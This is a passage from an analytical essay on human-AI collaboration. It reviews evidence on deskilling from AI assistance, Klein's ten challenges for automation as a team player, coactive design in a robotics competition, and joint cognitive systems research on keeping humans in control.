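- With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is still below their earlier rate without it. This difference could be chance too. If it is real, either the software did not make up for what the doctors had lost, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

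Disuse is also an odd explanation, because the doctors were still doing almost half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they had become less motivated and less focused when the software was off. Such a lapse of attention would be just as bad for the patient as a loss of skill, but it should be easier to reverse.

A later trial in Norway fits this reading. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after its removal. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The later trial used a slightly different measure, the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

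| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients and found that neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. They suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors' unaided work was measured while they were still using AI on other days.

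The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. These doctors also gained nothing from the software, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose anything. The evidence for lasting deskilling among experienced doctors is weak.

### Learning with AI

The evidence is stronger for people still learning a skill, because researchers have run randomised trials. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes one by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school maths students. Students who could use GPT-4 freely did 48% better on practice problems than students without it, but 17% worse on the exam, which everyone took without AI.

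*Faster Completion, Less Learning* also reports an original study of millions of interactions with a commercial learning platform. It compares problems that students could readily hand to an AI with problems they could not, and supervised work with unsupervised work. Generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they learned from them. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the result is less certain than one from a trial, but it reflects students' ordinary work over almost three years.

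Adults show a similar pattern over much shorter periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) includes a reading comprehension experiment with 168 participants. About half had an AI assistant for the first problems and then lost it. On the last three problems, they answered 76% correctly, compared with 89% for people who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped more questions, so some of the gap may come from reluctance to continue without help.

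*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers with access to AI gained less mastery of an unfamiliar software library. It also cites an experiment that found no later loss of skill, and warns that the short experiments do not establish a lasting loss.

People are likely to miss the problem because their results look good while they have the help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. The people who asked may have been weaker to begin with, so the gap is weak evidence that the help harmed their skills. But their scores with AI consistently overstated how well they later did without it.

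Better design can prevent some of the damage. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people took fewer answers from the AI when given metacognitive feedback, which directs their attention to their own thinking. It also notes that assistants that ask questions or hold back the answer can prevent the later drop in performance. But neither approach has yet made people better on their own than people who never had AI, so the algebra comparison remains a hope. In the best results so far, learners using these restrained designs ended up about where they would have been anyway.

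### In command but out of practice

The polyp detector meets Shneiderman's requirements for a supertool fairly well. The doctor steers the camera, decides what to remove and can ignore every mark on the screen. The student using GPT-4 is also in control, since she chooses what to ask and what to copy. Yet the student learned less, and the doctor may find fewer polyps when the software is off. Shneiderman's stated goal, in his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, is to "amplify, rather than erode, human agency", but a tool that gives a person full control can still, over time, erode her ability to exercise it.

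A defender of supertools therefore has to judge them both by how well people perform with them and by how well people perform without them after months of use. Makers have little reason to measure unaided performance. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the large datasets on how people use AI contain almost no information about what those people learned.

The theory also has to specify which skills people need to stay in control. A doctor who can no longer spot a polyp unaided cannot tell when the detector has missed one, so her power to overrule it is much less useful. Designers and employers would have to provide practice in those skills, and probably feedback, since plenty of practice was apparently not enough for the Polish doctors. A hospital could show each doctor her detection rate on days without AI.

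One could reply that some skills are not worth keeping. Socrates objected to writing, and arithmetic teachers objected to calculators. Few drivers of automatic cars regret that they can't use a clutch. Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues (2025) ask in *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* when "lazy" becomes "resource reallocation". A programmer who stops writing routine code may spend the time deciding what the program should do.

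This reply is right about many skills. It is most convincing when the tool is nearly always available, its failures are obvious, and the user can judge the result without the skill that produced it. An automatic gearbox meets all three conditions. The polyp detector does not meet the second, because a doctor who trusts it cannot tell a missed polyp from a healthy bowel. If a future detector found more polyps than any doctor could, whether or not a doctor helped it, hospitals could reasonably let doctors lose the unaided skill and plan for breakdowns in some other way. The software in the Norwegian trial fell far short of that, since it did not help experienced doctors at all.

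Practising a skill that an expert can safely drop may be how a novice develops judgement. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite a study of students who used AI to debug machine-learning code. Those who already understood the problem asked specific questions and did well, while the others followed the AI down unproductive paths. A trainee programmer who never writes routine code may not acquire the judgement that a senior programmer gained from writing it and keeps after she stops.

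Sarkar would protect human thinking even if machines did it better, because he considers the ability to think well essential to agency and to a flourishing life. That is a claim about what people should value, so no detection rate can settle it. It does affect who should decide whether a skill is kept, since an employer may be content to lose one that software now supplies, while the worker may want to keep it for her own satisfaction or her next job.

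## The case for designing machines as team players

An operator who has kept her skills can still fail if the automation hands her a problem without warning. Researchers in human-autonomy teaming have worked on this for decades. They argue that once a machine acts with some autonomy on a task it shares with people, those people must be able to predict it, redirect it and know what it is doing. Good teammates make this possible for one another, usually without thinking about it, so it makes sense to use research on teamwork to find out what a machine would have to do.

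### What team members owe one another

Klein's list of ten challenges, which Shneiderman cites as a warning, comes from *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004). Klein and colleagues begin by defining joint activity as an extended set of actions by people who are coordinating with each other, and they think it has four requirements.

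The first is a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to work together and keep the coordination from breaking down. Each party accepts that it may have to put off some of its own short-term goals, and that it must tell the others if it intends to drop out. Drivers have such a compact about the rules of the road. A driver rushing a passenger to hospital may switch on her emergency blinkers to warn others that she has become less predictable.

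The parties also need common ground, meaning shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that are relevant to the work. Common ground weakens as a situation changes, so people have to keep checking and repairing it. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell from the display whether one of his staff had noticed the event, so he called the man to make sure.

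Mutual predictability lets each person plan around what the others will do. Teams that have worked together for years get it from experience, while organisations with high staff turnover rely more on written procedures. Directability is the ability to change what the others are doing when conditions or priorities shift.

### An autopilot hands back the aircraft

Klein and colleagues mention a case in aviation where automation meets none of these requirements. Suppose ice builds up faster on an airliner's left wing than on its right. The left wing loses lift, and the aircraft starts to roll left. The autopilot moves the control surfaces a little to correct this, and a little more as the ice thickens. Because the aircraft stays level, the pilots see nothing wrong. After twenty minutes the autopilot reaches the limit of the correction it can apply and disconnects. The aircraft suddenly rolls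 left, and the pilots must level it before they have worked out why. Klein and colleagues call this a "bumpy transfer of control" and say the general problem has played a part in several accidents and incidents.

The autopilot broke the Basic Compact because it spent twenty minutes nearing the limit of its ability to correct and alerted the pilots only when it disconnected. Common ground was also lost, since the pilots believed the aircraft was flying normally and the autopilot did not show them its growing correction, the only sign that it was not. They could not predict the disconnection. They could have redirected the autopilot, for instance by setting it to descend into warmer air, but they had no reason to.

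Designers usually respond to such cases with an alarm that sounds when some quantity crosses a fixed threshold. Klein and colleagues object that a fixed threshold is nearly always too early or too late. An alarm at 30% of the autopilot's limit might sound so often in ordinary turbulence that pilots learned to ignore it, while one at 95% might leave them only a few seconds to react. A good first officer would do better by telling the captain that she was holding more and more correction and suspected ice. Unless it was urgent, she would wait until the captain had finished talking on the radio.

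Applied to the autopilot, the ten challenges would require roughly the following:

| Challenge | What the autopilot would have to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Basic Compact | Warn the pilots before it becomes unable to do its part |
| 2. Adequate models | Estimate whether the pilots already know about the ice |
| 3. Predictability | Correct the roll in a way the pilots can anticipate |
| 4. Directability | Let the pilots limit how far it may go before it consults them |
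| 5. Revealing status and intentions | Show how much correction it is applying and how much is left |
| 6. Interpreting signals | Recognise from the pilots' actions that they have understood |
| 7. Goal negotiation | Propose giving up the planned altitude to get out of the ice |
| 8. Collaboration | Treat the flight plan as provisional and revise it with the pilots |
| 9. Attention management | Raise the problem at a suitable moment, with suitable urgency |
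| 10. Cost control | Do all this without making the pilots confirm every small correction |

One extra gauge on an instrument panel could meet the fifth challenge. The second, sixth and seventh are much harder, because the software would need some representation of what the pilots know and want. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into a Basic Compact, and that future agents might at best be team members in the way a young child or a novice can be, literal-minded and poor at anticipating. Today's AI agents are far better at following a conversation than that comparison suggests, but that doesn't mean they will notice when they are close to the limit of what they can do, as the autopilot needed to.

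Some of the requirements also conflict. A machine that adapts to its operator may become harder to predict, and Klein and colleagues expect the operator to be more reluctant to adapt in return. They also reject the common advice to build systems that people barely notice. In the 1997 debate, Shneiderman had accepted hidden adaptation as long as the controls stayed predictable. The autopilot in the icing case met that condition until it disconnected. Hidden adaptation seems safe while a machine has ample capacity left to compensate, but people need to see the adaptation once that capacity starts to run out.

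Other researchers have arrived at similar lists. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, reduce the essentials to two. Users must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it fluently when they see a need. Cila (2022), in *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared cooperative activity and lists design issues that include intelligibility, common ground, control, and offering and requesting help. This agreement is some evidence that the requirements do not depend on one theory of teamwork.

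### Coactive design

The ten challenges give engineers goals but don't specify what to build. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues developed a method for working that out. In *Coactive Design* (2014), they say they want robots to behave "less like teleoperated tools or independent automatons" and more like interdependent teammates. Bradshaw also co-wrote the ten challenges, and he and Johnson worked at the Florida institute where Ford and colleagues compared AI to glasses.

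Johnson and colleagues use "interdependence" to mean the relationships two parties use to manage what each needs from the other in a joint activity. Interdependence is "hard" when one party lacks something it must have, as when a robot that can lift at most 50 pounds has to move a heavier box. It is "soft" when a party could manage alone but would do better with help, as when someone says "watch your step" or mentions that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues think soft interdependence often separates great teams from good ones, although they offer this as an observation, not a measured result.

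Meeting one need can create another. A guide dog helps a blind person get around obstacles, but she then needs a way to tell the dog where she wants to go. So a designer who adds a feature has to then check what new needs it creates.

The method turns these needs into requirements of three kinds:

- Observability: each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status, and of what it knows about the task and the surroundings.
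- Predictability: each party's actions are regular enough for the other to rely on when planning its own.
- Directability: each party can influence what the other does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

All three apply in both directions, so the machine should also be able to observe, predict and direct the person to some extent. The designer aims to provide enough of each for the relationships she has chosen to support, because too much information can be as harmful as too little.

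To find out what is enough, the designer draws up an interdependence analysis table. She breaks the task into steps and lists what each step requires. For each one, she rates how well one party could perform it and how much the other could help, then swaps the roles and rates them again. She colour-codes the ratings. The performer is green if it can do the step alone, yellow if it is not fully reliable, orange if it has some of the ability but not enough, and red if it has none. The helper is red if it cannot help, orange if its help is necessary, yellow if its help would make success more likely, and green if its help would save effort.

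Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA held in 2013. Each team operated a simulated humanoid robot from a distance, with a delay of at least half a second. One task was to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn on a valve. For three of the steps in picking up the hose, with the robot performing and the operator helping, the analysis comes out roughly like this:

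| Step | Robot as performer | Operator as helper | What the interface has to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | Red: cannot do it | Orange: must supply this | Video of the scene, and a way to tell the robot where the hose is |
| Position the hand | Yellow: sometimes gets it wrong | Yellow: can make it more reliable | A preview of where the arm will go, and a way to change it |
| Check the grasp | Red: cannot do it | Orange: must supply this | A view that the hand does not block, and a chance to stop and try again |

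The table helped the team decide where to spend its time. An operator can recognise a hose at a glance, so the engineers did not write software to do that. The operator dragged a virtual hose onto the picture until it lined up with the real one. With a half-second delay, she could do almost nothing to help the robot keep its balance, so the engineers worked hard on making it walk reliably by itself.

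The operator positioned the hand by moving a virtual copy of the robot's arm on the screen. The copy turned green if the real arm could reach that position and red if it could not, so she knew what would happen before she gave the command. She used the virtual arm for 99% of her arm commands in the hose task. The engineers had also kept a slower control that moved each joint separately. Without it, the team would have failed three of its five runs, though a designer who looked only at how often people used each control might have removed it.

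The team learned most from a failed attempt to automate the grasp. The engineers recorded a successful grasp and played it back. The robot could not check its own grip, and the recording played without pausing, so the operator could not check it either. After many failures, the engineers let her play the recording one step at a time with a preview of the next movement. She could then see a mistake coming but could only abandon the attempt. In the final version she could also change, repeat or skip a step. She needed to be able to correct a problem as well as see it, and the same would be true of the pilots in the icing case. Over the five runs, the team used 50 recorded sequences, half of them without intervention. Eight failed, and the operator recovered from all eight.

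Johnson and colleagues' team won the competition with 52 points out of 60, while the runner-up, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, scored 39. Both teams' robots fell 12 times, so better balance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The result is encouraging, especially since DARPA had limited the teams' bandwidth to favour more autonomous robots. But it is only one example of the method in use, and the competition was not designed to test the method. Only the finished systems competed, so the winning team may simply have had better engineers or a better interface.

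### Where a team begins

Researchers need a shared definition of "teammate" to compare their results, but the field has not agreed on one. Thomas O'Neill, a psychologist at the University of Calgary, proposed a definition in his slides for a talk on a review of 76 studies (O'Neill, in *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*). He defines a human-autonomy team as one or more people and one or more autonomous agents who depend on each other in their work and its results, and who pursue a common goal. His definition also requires that people recognise each agent as a team member with a distinct role.

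O'Neill and his colleagues count a machine as an autonomous agent from level five of the ten levels of automation, where it acts once a person approves. They call levels five and six partial autonomy, and level seven and above high autonomy. They regard machines below level five, which can only offer or narrow down options, as tools. Budget software that files a draft when the manager clicks a button would therefore be an agent at level five, while software that only suggests three possible budgets would be a tool.

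The threshold excludes less than it might appear to. An autofocus camera sets the focus without the photographer's approval, and an airbag inflates regardless of what the driver wants, so both score at least seven. Nobody calls an airbag a teammate, because nobody recognises it as having a role on a team. The definition therefore depends mainly on the recognition requirement, and so on what people think. Of the two companies with identical budget software, the one that put it on the organisation chart might have a human-autonomy team when the other does not. This definition may suit a psychologist studying how people see machines, but it gives a designer little guidance about what to build.

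O'Neill seems aware of the problem. He admits in his slides that the studies did not always establish whether people saw the agent as a team member, and that the threshold for telling teammates from tools needs further work. His approach is also in some tension with coactive design. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) call levels of autonomy "incomplete and insufficient" as a model for designing human-machine teams because they take too little account of interdependence. Shneiderman rejects the same scale for a different reason, so on this point he is closer to Johnson and Bradshaw than O'Neill is.

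Other definitions are stricter. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* reserves "teaming" for the closest kind of collaboration, and only when it includes social bonding. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, also treat social elements as central. An autopilot could meet all ten of Klein's challenges without meeting these definitions, since pilots need not feel any bond with it.

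Researchers have used the term for very different arrangements. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, examined 54 experiments and sorted them by features such as who leads, how the members communicate and how much they depend on each other. They found five main types of team, and eight experiments that didn't resemble any of the others. In one experiment, a guard at a door used an AI's facial recognition to decide whom to let in. In another, two people and an AI flew a photographic reconnaissance mission together.

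Hughes and Habli found that a common role for the human was to accept or reject the AI's recommendation and make the final decision, as in 18 of the experiments. The AI advised people in 32 experiments and managed them in only two. Shneiderman could reasonably call many of these systems supertools, so a finding about "human-AI teams" may come from an experiment with a supertool and may not hold for an AI agent that works by itself for hours.

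### Who keeps authority

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, considered Shneiderman's objections in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on AI for the military. The report says that his arguments have merit and that the AI systems of the time fell well short of what an effective teammate needs. But it also says there is value in spelling out those needs and trying to meet them.

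The committee's report gives several reasons. People and AI can meet the ordinary definition of a team because they can have interdependent roles in a task that neither could do alone. A soldier's helmet and map, by contrast, have no role of their own and cannot adjust to what he is doing. Good teams adapt to changing demands and back each other up, and designers who study them may be able to build machines that do the same. The last reason, probably the best, is that the need for coordination grows as machines become more capable. Unlike a hammer, an agent that can reorganise a supply route while its commander is asleep requires a lot of coordination.

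The committee agrees with Shneiderman on authority. It reports general agreement in the field that a person should be in charge of the team, because people are legally and morally responsible for their actions and perform better when they are closely engaged. Like Xu and Gao, it rejects the idea that being on a team implies equal authority. It also doubts that a human-AI team will outperform people or AI alone unless the people can understand and predict the AI, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its input, and control it in time.

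The last condition is the hardest to meet in a hand-back. The report describes a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves performance in normal conditions but makes people more dependent on it. The National Academies therefore expect worse problems when it fails. The report also describes an "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its operators are to have the information they need and be able to take over. Keeping the pilots informed throughout the flight helps somewhat, but it uses some of the attention the automation was supposed to save.

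The committee also proposes measuring an AI system's "over-promise rate", the share of relevant situations in which the system does less than its users expect. The committee gives the example of an ordinary watch, which people trust because they expect it only to tell the right time. Designers can lower the rate by improving the system or by leading people to expect less. This gives Shneiderman's side an argument, because if the word "teammate" raises expectations, it will raise the over-promise rate of any system that has not improved to match.

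The committee acknowledges that much of the report's case for the team metaphor rests on the committee's own judgement. It adds that no existing model can show which features of a team matter most when one member is an AI.

### Machines as another species

Nancy Cooke, who studies teams at Arizona State University, accepts that machines can be teammates but doesn't want designers to model them on people. In the forum discussion *Tools or Teammates?*, she quotes one of her articles, which suggests that "we may do better to consider machine teammates as members of another species". She gives designers the same advice, "Don't Replicate Ourselves", on a slide in *The Future Workforce*.

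Cooke takes the comparison with animals quite literally. In an interview with the podcast Mindworks, she described talking to people in the US military's working dog and marine mammal programmes, partly to learn how a dog comes to understand what its handler intends. She hopes designers can build some of that understanding into AI. She considers a group a team if its members depend on one another, whether or not they are all human.

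If a machine is another species, its designers should give it a role that suits its own abilities. The people who work with it have to learn what it can and cannot do. According to Cooke's slides, people and technology need to train together, and the technology needs to understand the team's larger task. A search drone that had data only on its own flight path could not detect that the rescuers had moved to another building.

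The National Academies give a similar example from the 2021 collapse of an apartment building in Surfside, Florida, where rescuers worked with trained dogs and drones, neither of which had to search as a person would. Cooke's proposal therefore avoids much of the imitation that Shneiderman objects to, while keeping the coordination questions that teaming researchers care about.

But the comparison has limits. Dogs and people both feel fatigue and fear, and a handler can often see that her dog is tired or unsure. A machine shows such things only if someone has designed it to. A dog also changes little from day to day. Stephen Gilbert of Iowa State University pointed out in the same forum that a software update can make what people have learned about a voice assistant's abilities out of date. A team that had trained with an AI agent for a month might have to start again after a new release.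 The National Academies also caution that methods for human-AI teams may or may not resemble those that work for teams of people or of people and animals.

### Whether a good tool would do as well

Shneiderman could accept nearly every item on Klein's list without calling the autopilot a teammate. Under his own design rules, machines should already be predictable and controllable, acknowledge each action, and show their progress. The autopilot could be improved like any other tool. A gauge for the growing correction would make it observable, an estimate of the time left before it reached its limit would make it more predictable, and a button to start a descent would make it easier to direct.

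The interface that won the robotics competition also supports Shneiderman's side. The operator dragged a virtual arm across the screen, saw at once whether the real arm could reach, and decided whether to give the command. This is very close to the direct manipulation he defended in 1997. Johnson and colleagues concede that "a creative designer could have developed these without Coactive Design".

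The Basic Compact looks harder for a tool to satisfy because it involves accepting the team's goals and one's own role, but a designer can specify much of the behaviour it requires, such as giving notice before dropping out. Even goal negotiation could be a message that offers the pilots a choice between holding their altitude and escaping the ice. The remaining requirement is real commitment to a shared goal, which a tool cannot have. Klein and colleagues did not think the machines of their day could have it either, and the robot that won the competition did so without it.

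Teaming researchers can answer that their method matters more than the list it produces. A designer who thinks of her product as a tool starts with what the user will want to do and how the machine should respond. She has less reason to ask what the user needs to know while attending to something else, or what the machine should detect about the user. Michael Rayo of Ohio State University adds, in *Tools or Teammates?*, that calling such machines tools is dangerous too, because the word hides their effect on how people think. Once a machine draws conclusions from data, it influences what its users notice and how they interpret what they see. In the icing case, the autopilot kept the aircraft level, as its pilots had instructed, and an engineer who tested it against that instruction would have passed it. She would have found the fault only by asking what the pilots and the autopilot needed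 from each other during those twenty minutes.

This is a strong argument for analysing joint activity, but it does not show that designers need the analysis to find the requirements. Johnson and colleagues had their interdependence table and still automated the grasp in a way that shut the operator out, and repeated failure did much to change their minds. Shneiderman was thinking about tools when he decided that a pain-relief system should explain to patients why it limits their dose. It is more plausible that the analysis helps designers find such problems more reliably, and before operators meet them in use. Researchers could test this by asking several groups of engineers to design the same system, giving only half of the groups the table, and counting the bad hand-backs when operators use each design.

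## Joint cognitive systems: judging the whole system

Testing an autopilot by itself can show whether it follows instructions, but not whether a crew can fly safely with it. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, and David Woods, who co-wrote the ten challenges, developed the joint cognitive systems approach, which judges the crew and the autopilot together by how well they keep control of the flight. Hollnagel and Woods care much more about that control than about what to call the autopilot.

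Hollnagel and Woods define a cognitive system as one that can change its behaviour in the light of experience to achieve "specific anti-entropic ends", which roughly means keeping a process in order (quoted in *Cognitive systems*, Bade's 2008 review of two of their books). A person qualifies, and so do some machines. A joint cognitive system is a cognitive system together with whatever it works with, which may be another cognitive system, a physical object or a rule (Sanderson, 2017, *Understanding Cognitive Work*). A pilot with a paper checklist is therefore a joint cognitive system, and so is an airline with its crews, aircraft and maintenance schedule.

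Designers often list the tasks in a job and assign each to whichever does it better, a person or a machine. Hollnagel and Woods reject this method, along with the ten levels of automation, because it assumes that a machine can take over one task without changing the others. Bade also cites a rule from Woods that two parties are not cooperating when one of them does all the work.

### How a joint system keeps control

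Hollnagel describes control as a cycle. On an aircraft it might go like this:

1. Something happens, such as the aircraft starting to descend too fast.
2. The event, and the feedback from the instruments, change the crew's understanding of the situation.
3. That understanding leads to an action, such as raising the nose.
4. The action, together with outside disturbances such as wind, produces the next event.

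Each turn of the cycle takes time, because the crew has to work out what has happened and choose what to do. If this takes longer than the situation allows, the crew falls behind and is increasingly forced to react to events. A crew can gain time, for instance by asking air traffic control for permission to circle.

Several such cycles run at once. In Hollnagel's extended model, one sets goals such as the destination, another tracks progress along the flight path, another sets values such as the speed, and the fastest moves the controls. This resembles Shneiderman's "time frames of control", but Hollnagel pays more attention to how the cycles inform one another. For example, a crew might handle a damaged engine well but forget to check whether the plane can still land on the planned runway.

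Hollnagel also distinguishes four modes of control. The criteria here are those Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues list in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (2026), with an example of what a crew might do after losing an engine.

| Mode | Time people feel they have | How they check results | How they choose the next action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | Too little | Barely | At random | Moves levers without a plan |
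| Opportunistic | Just enough | By concrete effects | From habit or association | Deals with the loudest alarm |
| Tactical | Enough | In detail | From plans and experience | Works through the engine checklist |
| Strategic | Plenty | Thoroughly | From models and predictions | Also works out what the weather will be at each airport |

Another criterion is the number of goals, which falls from several in the strategic mode to one in the scrambled mode, but Woltjer and colleagues found this criterion difficult to apply.

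### A descent in which nothing breaks

An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its users did not expect, often while working exactly as its designers intended. Suppose an airliner's pilot can set the autopilot to descend at either a chosen angle or a chosen rate. She uses the same dial for both, and the display shows two digits with a small label for the mode, so "33" can mean 3.3 degrees or 3,300 feet a minute depending on the label.

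The approach chart calls for a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, and the pilot dials 33. She does not notice that the autopilot is still set to feet per minute, as an earlier instruction from air traffic control had required. At 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent would take the aircraft down at about 800 feet a minute, but the autopilot takes it down at 3,300, about four times as fast.

The crew's cycle of control now reinforces their mistake, because the pilots see the number they expected and turn to the landing checklist. The altimeter shows the aircraft losing height too quickly, but they have no reason to look at it. If they are in cloud 3,000 feet above the ground, they believe it would take about three minutes and 40 seconds to descend that far, but it will take 55 seconds. When an alarm warns them of the ground, they may have only a few seconds to work out what is wrong, and they could go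 from tactical to scrambled control almost at once. French investigators considered this kind of mix-up one of the most likely explanations for the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992.

In this example, the dial, the display and the autopilot all work to specification, and the pilot enters the number from the chart. Blaming her for not reading the label is the kind of explanation Hollnagel distrusts. Bade quotes a 1983 paper in which Hollnagel called it a bias to assume that "human error" exists as something people can ask meaningful questions about. *The Human in Control* argues that blaming either the human or the technology may be reasonable for systems that designers can specify completely, but that most systems combining people and technology can't be specified that way.

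Hollnagel's 1983 claim seems too strong. The pilot did misread the mode, and better training might help her avoid doing so again. But it is more useful to ask why the wrong setting looked exactly like the right one. Showing "3300" in full would distinguish the two settings at very little cost.

The same thing can happen in desk work. Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), quotes a complaint about software for laying out integrated circuits. The program is built to do the whole job itself, but it stops with five wires unconnected and the engineer has to finish. She does not know why it put the other parts where it did, so she has to rethink the problem from the beginning. Although the program does nearly all of the layout when judged by itself, it saves her very little work.

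### Evidence for the control modes

Hollnagel predicted that people would generally move through the modes in order. Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues reported the first independent test in *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model* (2001). They had 24 teams of four run a simulated gas network, with each person in charge of one region. A researcher watched videos of the teams and assigned each minute to a mode. Of the 280 changes of mode, 275 were to a neighbouring one. This agrees with the prediction, but the support is weaker than it looks, because someone who rates behaviour minute by minute on an ordered scale will tend to see gradual changes anyway.

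Stanton and colleagues' comparison of working arrangements is more useful to a designer. They gave each team one of two displays, and had some teams work in one room while others worked apart and communicated by video and telephone. Compared with the teams in one room, the separated teams spent less time in tactical control with one display and more time in scrambled control with the other. An engineer who tested only the software would have missed these differences.

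Woltjer and colleagues studied airline crews in a Boeing 747 simulator exercise. A change in the wind forced the crews to abandon their landing, the autopilot stopped following its heading, and a bird strike stopped one engine and damaged two others. Industry experts scored the crews on how many desirable actions they carried out. The researchers separately judged the control modes of nine crews, and those in higher modes generally had higher scores. One crew gave itself plenty of time, ran through its procedures and assessed the risks, and scored 75% on its second approach. Another turned towards the runway early, which left it too little time to manage the engines, and scored 13%.

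These results are plausible, but Woltjer and colleagues did not test the relationship statistically. They also picked crews with high and low scores, which makes a pattern easier to see. In a second exercise, on an Airbus A330, some of the lower-scoring crews were preoccupied with immediate tasks and discussed where to land only when they were close to Amsterdam, where the weather was getting worse. Crews that went to Brussels had gathered information earlier and scored higher. That comparison is partly circular, because not landing at Amsterdam was one of the six items in the score.

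Strategic control may not always be best. In *Adaptive Decision-Making Under Pressure* (2026), Kim, Stanslaski and Dorneich had 37 people play an air traffic control game. In complex tasks, people who planned more performed better if they felt they had mental capacity to spare, but worse if they felt they had little. The researchers say that validation of the model's mechanisms is still limited. For now, the modes are more useful for describing how people lose control than for measuring a new product.

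### Testing people and machines together

A very sensitive alarm can still be of little help to its operator. Suppose it catches 99% of faults but also sounds 5% of the time when nothing is wrong. If a fault occurs on one occasion in a thousand, only about one alarm in 50 is real, and an operator with other work to do will learn to ignore it. The alarm's makers could still accurately report that it misses hardly any faults. Woods cites analyses of people working with automatic detectors, in which a biased detector's output quickly loses value to the person, however sensitive the detector is alone.

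Morey and colleagues, who include Woods, developed a method called Joint Activity Testing for measuring such effects. It compares how people perform unaided with how they perform when an AI system does well, moderately and badly. In one study, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated how concerned they were about ten past intensive-care patients. When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse, where 100% worse means that their ratings did not distinguish emergencies from other cases at all.

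Testing the nurses and the AI separately would have made the combination look much safer, because the nurses on their own easily handled cases that the AI got wrong. A hospital could reasonably have expected them to correct the AI's mistakes. Some of the AI's predictions were wrong, but testing it alone could not show how badly they would mislead the nurses. Joint tests are expensive, however, and Morey and colleagues acknowledge that they are slower than automated tests of an algorithm. A hospital might have to pay for another round after a major software update.

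A person and a machine together can also do better than either alone. McCarthy describes a study in which chemists correctly identified compounds with particular properties about 66% of the time, and a machine did so about 72% of the time. When the chemists' intuition guided the machine's data gathering, accuracy rose to about 76%. He says there have been few measurable examples of such a gain.

As Bade explains, Hollnagel and Woods distinguish a machine that amplifies its operator's abilities from one that interprets the process for her. They want designers to aim for amplification. A surgical robot is mostly an amplifier. A nurse who reads only a risk score is using an interpreter, and her knowledge of the patient may become shallow and dependent on how the software presents him. Shneiderman also favors amplification, but Hollnagel and Woods would be warier of some of his methods. They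 warn that menus and icons make a system easier to use only in situations the designer anticipated, and can become a "strait-jacket" in others. Shneiderman's sliders and checkboxes could have the same effect.

### Two cognitive agents, with the human as leader

Xu and Gao adapt the approach to AI by treating the human and the AI as two cognitive agents within one joint system. Each agent forms its own understanding of the situation. They exchange information through a common interface and share goals, decisions and control, with the human leading.

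Xu and Gao's main example is driving. In most automated cars that still need a driver, the driver's job is to supervise the machine, a role they consider unsustainable. They want the driver and car to work together, dividing the tasks differently as conditions change. Even in a car that could drive itself anywhere, they want a human to be the final controller in an emergency, for instance by remote control over a 5G network. That part looks difficult, because the signal delay that makes steering taxis remotely risky would be most dangerous in an emergency.

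The model mainly adds a separate understanding of the situation for the machine. Hollnagel's cycle has only one understanding, which belongs to the joint system. With two, a designer can ask where they differ and how either agent would find out. During the descent, an AI with the approach chart could detect that 3,300 feet a minute did not match it and ask the pilot which setting she meant. A simple automatic check could catch that mistake too. The model should be more useful when an AI has inferred a goal that nobody stated, because the AI could then misunderstand the task in ways no designer had listed.

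But Xu and Gao also use Endsley's situation awareness model. Woltjer and colleagues explain that Hollnagel meant his own models as an alternative to treating thought as information processing, and to related ideas such as situation awareness. Endsley's model probably makes Xu and Gao's framework easier to turn into software, but it may draw attention back to what happens inside each part of the system.

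Xu and Gao also describe a smaller system than Hollnagel and Woods do. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) observes that most models of human-machine teaming assume one person with one machine, whereas many scattered teams and technologies respond to a pandemic or a wildfire. Xu and Gao allow for several AI agents on the machine's side, but their diagram has only two parties.

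Xu and Gao reported no test of the model in their 2024 article. They called it a conceptual framework that needed further work and validation, and said they were exploring its use in self-driving cars. The obvious experiment would compare drivers in a car built on their model with drivers in a well-designed conventional one, and include some cases in which the car's software interprets the road incorrectly.

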